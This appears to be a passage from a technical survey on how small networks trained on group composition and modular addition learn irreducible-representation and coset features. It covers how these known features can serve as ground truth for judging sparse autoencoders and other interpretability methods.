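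Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup of Chughtai and colleagues with 128 networks on S_5 and 100 on S_6, and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input a neuron received from one group element took only a few distinct values, and that the elements sharing a value formed a coset. To measure this, they divided the sum of the variances within a subgroup's cosets by the total variance. For one neuron and a subgroup of order 20, this ratio fell from 2.96 to below 10⁻⁵ between steps 100,000 and 130,000. They searched all 156 subgroups of S_5 and all 1,455 of S_6, and found a subgroup with a ratio below 1 for over 99.2% of the neurons. For most neurons, the ratio was below 10⁻⁶.

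They worked out how such a neuron functions. Suppose it tests whether the product ab moves object 5 to place 1. The left input is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when a moves the object in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively, to place 1. The right input is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when b moves object 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The two inputs cancel exactly when b moves object 5 to the place whose object a moves to place 1. Otherwise, this neuron or a partner with reversed signs fires, which rules out that ab moves object 5 to place 1. Together, the 25 tests of this kind identify a permutation in S_5.

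Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways that their account made predictions about:

| Change to the S_5 networks | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

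All the predictions held, but most of them also follow from the theory of single-irrep neurons. A quadratic neuron computes with the joint term 2u_a v_b, which stays the same if both inputs change sign and reverses if only one does. The absolute value also worked in place of ReLU in the previous section's network for addition modulo 23. Because 23 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the trivial one and itself, so cosets cannot explain this result. The concentration itself is stronger evidence for cosets, because matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect a neuron to take the same value on a whole coset.

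Stander and colleagues also explained why the scores resemble characters. The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves fixed, which is 1 + χ(abc⁻¹), where χ is the character of the standard irrep. In S_3, this count is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for a rotation, and the character is 2, 0 and −1. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the character, plus the constant 1, without multiplying matrices.

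### How one vector fits both accounts

The S_3 table in the first section shows why the same weights could support both conclusions. The column ρ₂₁ lies entirely in the standard irrep. It is also constant on the left cosets of {e, s}, with values 0 on {e, s}, √3/2 on {r, rs} and −√3/2 on {r², r²s}. The column ρ₁₂ is constant on the right cosets of {e, s}.

The functions that are constant on each of this subgroup's three left cosets form a three-dimensional space, made up of the constant functions and two dimensions of the standard irrep. So any function with this coset pattern lies in the standard irrep once its mean is subtracted. The same is true in S_n for the subgroup that keeps one object in place.

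A function in a single irrep need not be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. In S_3, for instance, the function ρ₁₁ + 0.3ρ₁₂ + 0.1ρ₂₂, built from entries of the standard irrep, takes a different value on each of the six elements. A function that is constant on cosets can also combine several irreps. In S_5, 12 permutations map the first three objects among themselves, and they form a subgroup. With the mean removed, the function that marks the members of this subgroup has 56% of its weight in the standard irrep and 44% in a five-dimensional one, by the measure of Stander and colleagues. Neurons for such subgroups could therefore mix irreps, but in the trained networks they concentrated on one. Stander and colleagues could not explain this but suggested that margin maximization might be responsible.

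### Vectors that an irrep permutes

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that accounts for both observations. For each learned irrep with more than one dimension, the matrices ρ(g) permuted a finite set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. For the standard irrep of S_3, the vectors q₁, q₂, q₃ from the centre of the triangle to its corners form such a set. For S_5, the corresponding set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

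Up to scaling, the weights of one neuron are

u(a) = q_j · ρ(a)t, v(b) = −t · ρ(b)q_i, w(c) = −q_j · ρ(c)q_i,

where q_i and q_j belong to the ρ-set and t is a vector shared by all the neurons of the circuit. There is at least one neuron for every pair (q_j, q_i).

In S_3, ρ(b)q_i is the vector of the corner to which b sends corner i, so v(b) depends only on that corner. u(a) depends only on which corner a brings to j. These are the coset patterns of Stander and colleagues. The inputs cancel if ab sends corner i to corner j. If the neuron fires, its output weights lower the scores of the candidates c that send corner i to corner j. All three vectors are also combinations of matrix entries of one irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues had found.

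The circuit's total score has the form tr(Mρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)), where M is a fixed matrix that depends on t. This is a character only if M is a multiple of the identity matrix. For S_3, M never is, and the character explains between 50% and 80% of the variance in the scores, depending on t. For the dihedral group of a polygon with many corners, M is almost exactly a multiple of ttᵀ, and the character explains about half. For a cyclic group, whose matrices are all rotations, it explains all of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues measured about half for dihedral groups and nearly all for cyclic ones, which fits this pattern. But their 128 neurons could hold only a small sample of the 3,481 pairs of corners of a 59-sided polygon, so the agreement is suggestive but not a test.

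Wu and colleagues also used the structure to prove lower bounds on accuracy. These bounds were close to the true accuracy for many networks but not all, so the researchers' description is incomplete or imprecise for some networks.

In 2026, a single author posted informal experiments that tested the two older accounts against each other. They compared a dihedral and a dicyclic group, each with 104 elements, which have identical character tables but different subgroups. Probes for cosets found no information beyond what the learned irreps already supplied. However, the probes covered only normal subgroups (those whose left and right cosets coincide), and Stander and colleagues' circuits rely mainly on subgroups that are not normal. Networks trained on the dicyclic group took much longer to generalize. Some of that group's two-dimensional irreps cannot be written with real matrices, so with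 real weights their best three-way product is smaller by a factor of √2. This might contribute to the delay.

### Approximate cosets in modular addition

Because 113 is prime, the integers modulo 113 have no cosets other than single elements and the whole group, so *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses approximate cosets instead. The approach is modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a number modulo 15 is determined by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5, because each remainder places the number in one coset and the two cosets share exactly one number.

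A cosine wave does something similar when its frequency divides the modulus. Modulo 12, a wave of frequency 3 peaks at 0, 4 and 8, which form a subgroup. Modulo 113, a wave of frequency 14 peaks about every 8.07 steps, so it is high near 0, 8, 16 and so on, which do not form a subgroup. The paper defines an approximate coset as the set of elements on which a neuron is positive, with values that fall off with distance from the peaks. Intersecting the approximate cosets from several frequencies leaves one answer. In the paper's tests, this description fitted every architecture, including networks whose circuits combine the two inputs differently.

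On Z_p, irreps and approximate cosets are two readings of the same waves, so we cannot decide between them from the weights alone. The coset reading explains why a few frequencies are enough for correct answers, but not why training produces waves.

### Predictions against measurements

The table compares the theorems with measurements of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on 40% of the pairs, and of related transformers. Its columns have the same names as those in the previous section's comparison of assumptions.

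| | Margin | Vanishing weights | Small outputs | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One irrep per neuron? | yes | yes | yes | yes, for nearly all neurons examined |
| Rank-one coefficients? | yes, for real irreps | yes, with an exception | yes, with an exception | yes, where Wu and colleagues' formulas hold |
| All non-trivial irreps present? | yes for Z_p and S_5, no for S_6 | yes, if the network is wide enough | only by chance | usually not |
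| Low-dimensional irreps first? | no prediction | yes, for one-hot inputs | no prediction | often on S_5, not in general |

The exception is irreps that are equivalent to their conjugates but not realizable by real matrices, for which real weights need rank two.

The prediction of **one irrep per neuron** holds up best. It still holds with a different activation, with a different regularizer, and with most of the training pairs removed. It also accounts for a detail that puzzled Stander and colleagues, that neurons do not mix irreps even when a subgroup's cosets would permit it. They don't because a three-way product is largest when its factors do not mix irreps.

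In the formulas of Wu and colleagues, the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w are proportional to tq_jᵀ, −q_i tᵀ and −q_i q_jᵀ. Each has rank one, and the third is a positive multiple of the second times the first. This is the alignment that He and colleagues derive for quadratic neurons trained on the full table.

Their theorem doesn't predict the rest of the structure. Every direction within an irrep gives a quadratic neuron the same three-way product, so the theorem doesn't explain why neurons would learn vectors that the group permutes rather than others. It also doesn't explain why many neurons share one vector t, because the neurons in its setting don't influence one another. Cosets must therefore come from something outside the theorem, such as the ReLU, weight decay or the later interaction between neurons.

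The theorems predict that a trained network contains every irreducible representation, but most measurements find only some of them. For addition modulo 113, Chughtai and colleagues found 10 to 15 of the 56 frequencies in their one-hidden-layer networks and three or four in their transformers. If each of 128 neurons learned a random frequency, as in He and colleagues' theory for commutative groups, about 50 would appear. In that theory, the frequency that leads at initialization comes to dominate each neuron. This could explain why the frequencies change with the seed, but not why there are so few.

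Morwani and colleagues, by contrast, found every frequency in quadratic networks trained on the full table with the L_{2,3} penalty. Chughtai and colleagues applied weight decay to networks that multiply an embedding layer by a hidden layer and an output layer. As the previous section described, this combination penalizes a network for spreading over many irreps.

On S_5 the size of the ρ-sets suggests another reason. A set of n vectors requires a neuron for each of n² pairs. The smallest possible sets follow from the list of S_5 subgroups that Stander and colleagues give:

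| Irrep of S_5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Pairs | Learned in 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | very often |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Five-dimensional, two irreps | 5 | 6 and 10 | 36 and 100 | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks preferred the standard irrep to its product with the sign representation, since the two have the same dimension. The number of pairs could explain this, and a network with 128 neurons is too small for a complete six-dimensional circuit. But the number of pairs does not explain everything, because the two five-dimensional irreps appeared about equally often.

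For one-hot inputs, the ranking formula of Marchetti and colleagues puts low-dimensional irreps first. In the main S_5 network, the sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. The sign irrep also came first in all eight S_5 networks whose order Chughtai and colleagues list. But among the eight one-hidden-layer networks on dihedral groups, it came first in only four. It came third, seventh and eighth in three others and did not appear in the last. On A_5, three of four one-hidden-layer networks learned a four- or five-dimensional irrep before any three-dimensional one.

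These exceptions do not refute the formula, which held on S_3 under nearly the conditions it assumes (vanishing initial weights and the full set of sequences). With ordinary initial weights, a high-dimensional irrep can start with an advantage, and weight decay can later remove irreps that the network learned early. In some smaller S_5 networks, Chughtai and colleagues saw a higher-dimensional irrep replace the sign irrep late in training.

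## Using the derived features to test interpretability methods

Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out what it computes. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers often judge the tool by how well the sums reproduce the activations.

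An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its input without finding the directions the input is built from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions.

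Group composition networks offer a known answer of a different kind. They learn their features in training, and theorems predict what those features are.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a group and a training setup that one of the theorems covers.
2. Train the network.
3. Apply the group Fourier transform to the weights and check that they contain the predicted features.
4. Run the interpretability method on the activations, without using the group's structure or the number of features.
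5. Score the output against the features from step 3.

Step 3 is necessary because real training only approximates the theorems' conditions. Without it, a method could be penalized for missing a feature that the network never learned.

Whether a method can recover waves also depends on the setup. If a network solves modular addition exactly with one-hot targets, its p possible outputs are all equally far apart, and renaming the numbers leaves those distances unchanged. So no method can recover waves from these output vectors alone. The same is true of the input layer if all frequencies are equally strong and their phases are evenly spread.

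The templates of Marchetti and colleagues avoid this problem because they can give each irrep a different strength. The template on Z_20 has waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and amplitudes 1, 0.5 and 0.25. As a + b changes, the correct output moves around a circle in each of three planes, with radii in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. A successful method should find these three planes.

### Three scores

The inner product of a returned direction with the activation vector for each group element gives a function on the group. By Plancherel's theorem, the function's squared length is the sum of its power in each irrep. A pure direction has all its power in one irrep (together with its conjugate).

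The score should be compared with its chance level, which depends on the group. A random mean-zero function on S_3 has on average 80% of its power in the standard irrep, while one on Z_71 has only about 3% at each frequency.

For a sparse autoencoder, the score should use the direction, not the coefficient that multiplies it. Coefficients cannot be negative, so one can follow the positive half of a cosine wave and be zero elsewhere. Such a coefficient has only about 84% of its power at the wave's frequency, even if its direction lies exactly in the right plane.

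**Alignment of subspaces.** This test groups the returned directions by their strongest irrep and compares the span of each group with the subspace predicted for that irrep. If the columns of P and Q are orthonormal bases of the predicted and returned spaces, the sum of the squared entries of PᵀQ, divided by the dimension of the predicted space, is the fraction of that space that the method found. Dividing by the dimension of the returned space instead gives the fraction of the returned space that lies in the predicted one. Both fractions are needed, because a method that returned the whole space would score 1 on the first.

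An ablation test removes from the activations the directions that an interpretability method returns, then measures how much the loss rises. For squared error, the theory of Marchetti and colleagues predicts the increase. In the Z_20 example, removing frequency 1, 3 or 5 from the output should raise the loss from 0 to 5, 1.25 or 0.31 respectively.

The right answer also depends on the layer. A quadratic neuron that receives two waves of equal amplitude outputs a constant plus waves in a + b, a − b, 2a and 2b. Only the wave in a + b helps with the task, and it accounts for 40% of the neuron's variance. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a "Fourier fraction", the share of the hidden layer's variance that depends only on a + b. A perfect network of such neurons would have a Fourier fraction of 0.4, so a researcher who expected 1 would wrongly conclude that it had barely learned the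 task.

### Why one frequency is a plane

With real weights, frequencies k and p − k combine into one plane, which *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) describes as a two-dimensional Fourier block. Sine and cosine are only one possible pair of axes for this plane. Starting the wave at a different number rotates the axes within the same plane.

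Standard recovery scores do not account for this. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial activations, pairs each learned direction with a true one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The table gives that score for frequency 3 in the Z_20 example, with the sine and cosine as the true directions.

| Directions returned | Average cosine | Fraction of plane found | Rise in loss when removed |
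|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 1.00 | 1 | 1.25 |
| The same pair, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Cosine only | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Three directions, 120 degrees apart | 0.93 | 1 | 1.25 |

The average cosine penalizes the rotated pair, which is correct, and gives full marks to the single direction, which misses half of the feature. (It divides by the number of returned directions if that is smaller than the number of true ones.)

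The design of sparse autoencoders favours splitting a plane into several directions, for two reasons. First, adding non-negative multiples of two directions covers only a wedge, so a circle around the origin needs at least three directions unless a constant offset shifts it. Second, many autoencoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of their coefficients. With three evenly spaced directions of length 1, that sum averages about 1.65 times the circle's radius. With one direction for every point on the circle, it equals the radius, so the penalty favours more splitting.

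Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, name three ways an autoencoder can represent a curved shape. It captures the shape if a small, fixed set of directions reconstructs all of it, shatters it if different directions reconstruct different parts, and dilutes it if many overlapping directions contribute to the reconstruction. They tested autoencoders on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four directions were active at a time. They shattered the shapes when fewer were active and diluted them when more were.

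### What the score has to leave open

The theorems do not determine every detail of the trained weights. In He and colleagues' theory for commutative groups, each neuron's irrep and phase are random. Scoring a method fairly therefore requires taking the frequencies from the trained network rather than from the theorem or another run. For hidden activations, it also requires calculating each plane's position from the trained weights, because that position depends on the neurons' phases.

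For irreps with more than one dimension, even the size of the space a circuit uses can vary. The matrix entries of the standard irrep of S_5 span a 16-dimensional space of functions on the group. If all neurons of a circuit share one vector t, as in the formulas of Wu and colleagues, their left inputs span only a four-dimensional subspace. A method that returns four directions spanning this subspace would be right, but a score based on the full irrep would give it 25%.

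The singular value decomposition, a simple method that computes the strongest orthogonal directions of a matrix, can find planes. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) applied it to recurrent networks trained on modular addition. The singular vectors came in pairs, with one frequency per pair. Each run used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of the weight matrices was always twice that number.

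### Tests on modular addition and group networks

Few studies have run feature-finding methods on networks of this kind, and their results mostly concern feature counts, interactions between features, and interventions.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on a network that learned addition modulo 53. To estimate the effective number of features, they calculated each feature's share of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. This number fell sharply at epoch 60, when the network began to generalize. It correlated (r = 0.908) with the local learning coefficient, an independent measure of model complexity. The drop is consistent with the network replacing a lookup table with waves, but the number of features is not enough to identify those waves.

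The count also depends on the autoencoder's sparsity penalty and dictionary size. In a network with 64 hidden neurons that learned three sparse parity problems, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into several.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several layers from one list of features. It measures how much of a neuron's input comes from its largest feature. In a small language model that writes children's stories, a training penalty raised this share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. On modular addition, reconstruction quality fell sharply when the share went beyond 60%, because sine and cosine features share neurons.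 The theory predicts this sharing. A neuron with phase φ receives cos φ times the cosine feature minus sin φ times the sine feature, so it depends on both unless φ is a multiple of a quarter-turn. Forcing each neuron to use one feature would therefore break the network's mechanism.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) applies a method that looks for sparsely interacting features to a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, and labels the results by their Fourier transform. The labels switch between the pair cos(x + y) and cos(x − y) and the pair cos x cos y and sin x sin y, depending on which is sparser. Both pairs span the same plane, so the derived features have more than one correct form.

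Linear probes, which try to predict a chosen quantity from the activations, need care for a different reason. In a lookup table, the activation vectors for the p numbers are linearly independent, so a probe can recover any function of the number, including a cosine of any frequency. Finding a wave with a probe is therefore weak evidence unless the network uses few frequencies.

Causal interventions, in which researchers change part of a network and observe the effect, are also weaker evidence for an explanation than they seem. Stander and colleagues used interventions to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network to which that explanation could not apply, and the effects were in the same direction.

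Attribution methods estimate how much each component contributes to an output. *MIB* (2025), a general benchmark, confirms their value but questions whether sparse autoencoders are useful for finding known causal variables.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Wu and colleagues test an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. For a network trained on S_5, the calculation runs as follows:

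1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead of the correct answer in the idealized network. Its scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so one input pair is enough.
3. For each input pair, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this error. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

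A wrong explanation makes the error in step 3 larger, but it cannot push the bound above the true accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof also has to be faster. For m neurons, the direct check takes time proportional to m|G|³, and the proof m|G|².

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S_5:

| Basis of the bound | Networks | Mean accuracy bound |
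|---|---|---|
| Direct check of every pair | all | 100% |
| Vectors that the irrep permutes | all | 50.4% |
| Vectors that the irrep permutes | the 55% without a known deviation | 91.7% |
| Cosets | all | 0% |

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average and the direct check 2.20 seconds. The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two kinds of deviation. In some networks, the vector t varied among the neurons of a circuit. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In other networks, some of the required pairs of vectors had no neuron.

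Yet in all the networks they examined, each neuron had a single irrep and was nearly constant on cosets, so every network would have passed a check for either property. The single-irrep property that the theorems derive is therefore not enough to explain how a particular network reaches its answers.

The coset bound fails for a similar reason. Many different weights are constant on the same cosets, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves unspecified. Although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, Wu and colleagues point out that a bound of 0% is not strong evidence against one, because the proof based on it may be needlessly pessimistic.

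These proofs need an explanation written by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer, but errors accumulate across layers, so the bound for a whole language model is still vacuous.

### Do the results carry over to language models?

There are good reasons to doubt that group networks are a fair test of sparse autoencoders. The networks are tiny, and every frequency is active on every input, whereas sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover all features unless the features are extremely sparse.

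The assumption can fail badly. Suppose that a network for addition modulo 113 represents each number by five circles of radius 1 in orthogonal planes. An autoencoder whose directions lie inside these planes needs coefficients that add up to at least 5. If it instead has 113 directions, one for each number, it needs a single coefficient of √5, or about 2.24. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a lookup table, which reconstructs the activations perfectly but contains no waves. The power score would detect this, because each direction would have only 20% of its power at any one frequency. But an autoencoder that fails here may still work on features that really are sparse.

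Group networks may also lack superposition. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, and sparse autoencoders are meant to separate those features. Bereska and colleagues found no superposition in small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. When they compressed these networks below one neuron per effective feature, performance collapsed. They suspect that algorithmic tasks in general lack the sparse inputs that superposition requires.

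Periodic features also occur outside toy networks. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that language models represent numbers by features that are sparse in frequency. The feed-forward layers mainly use low frequencies to estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly use high frequencies for modular addition, such as working out whether the answer is even or odd. Parity is addition in Z_2, where the feature is a single direction. For most other periods, such as those of the last digit, the feature would be a plane.

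Curved features also appear outside arithmetic. Bhalla and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, arranges the days of the week in a circle. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on its activations, and all five used many more directions than such shapes have dimensions before the variance explained levelled off. So the splitting of planes, which a test on Z_p can measure exactly, is also a problem in language models.

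This makes a failure on a group network more informative than a success. A method that cannot find a plane when the network contains little else will probably have trouble finding one among the many features of a language model. A method that succeeds still has not been tested on sparse features or superposition.

The theorems carry over less well to language models. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch to add numbers used only low frequencies and were less accurate. Giving a randomly initialized model the number embeddings from a pre-trained one restored its performance. The high-frequency features therefore seem to depend on pre-training on text, which none of the theorems describes.
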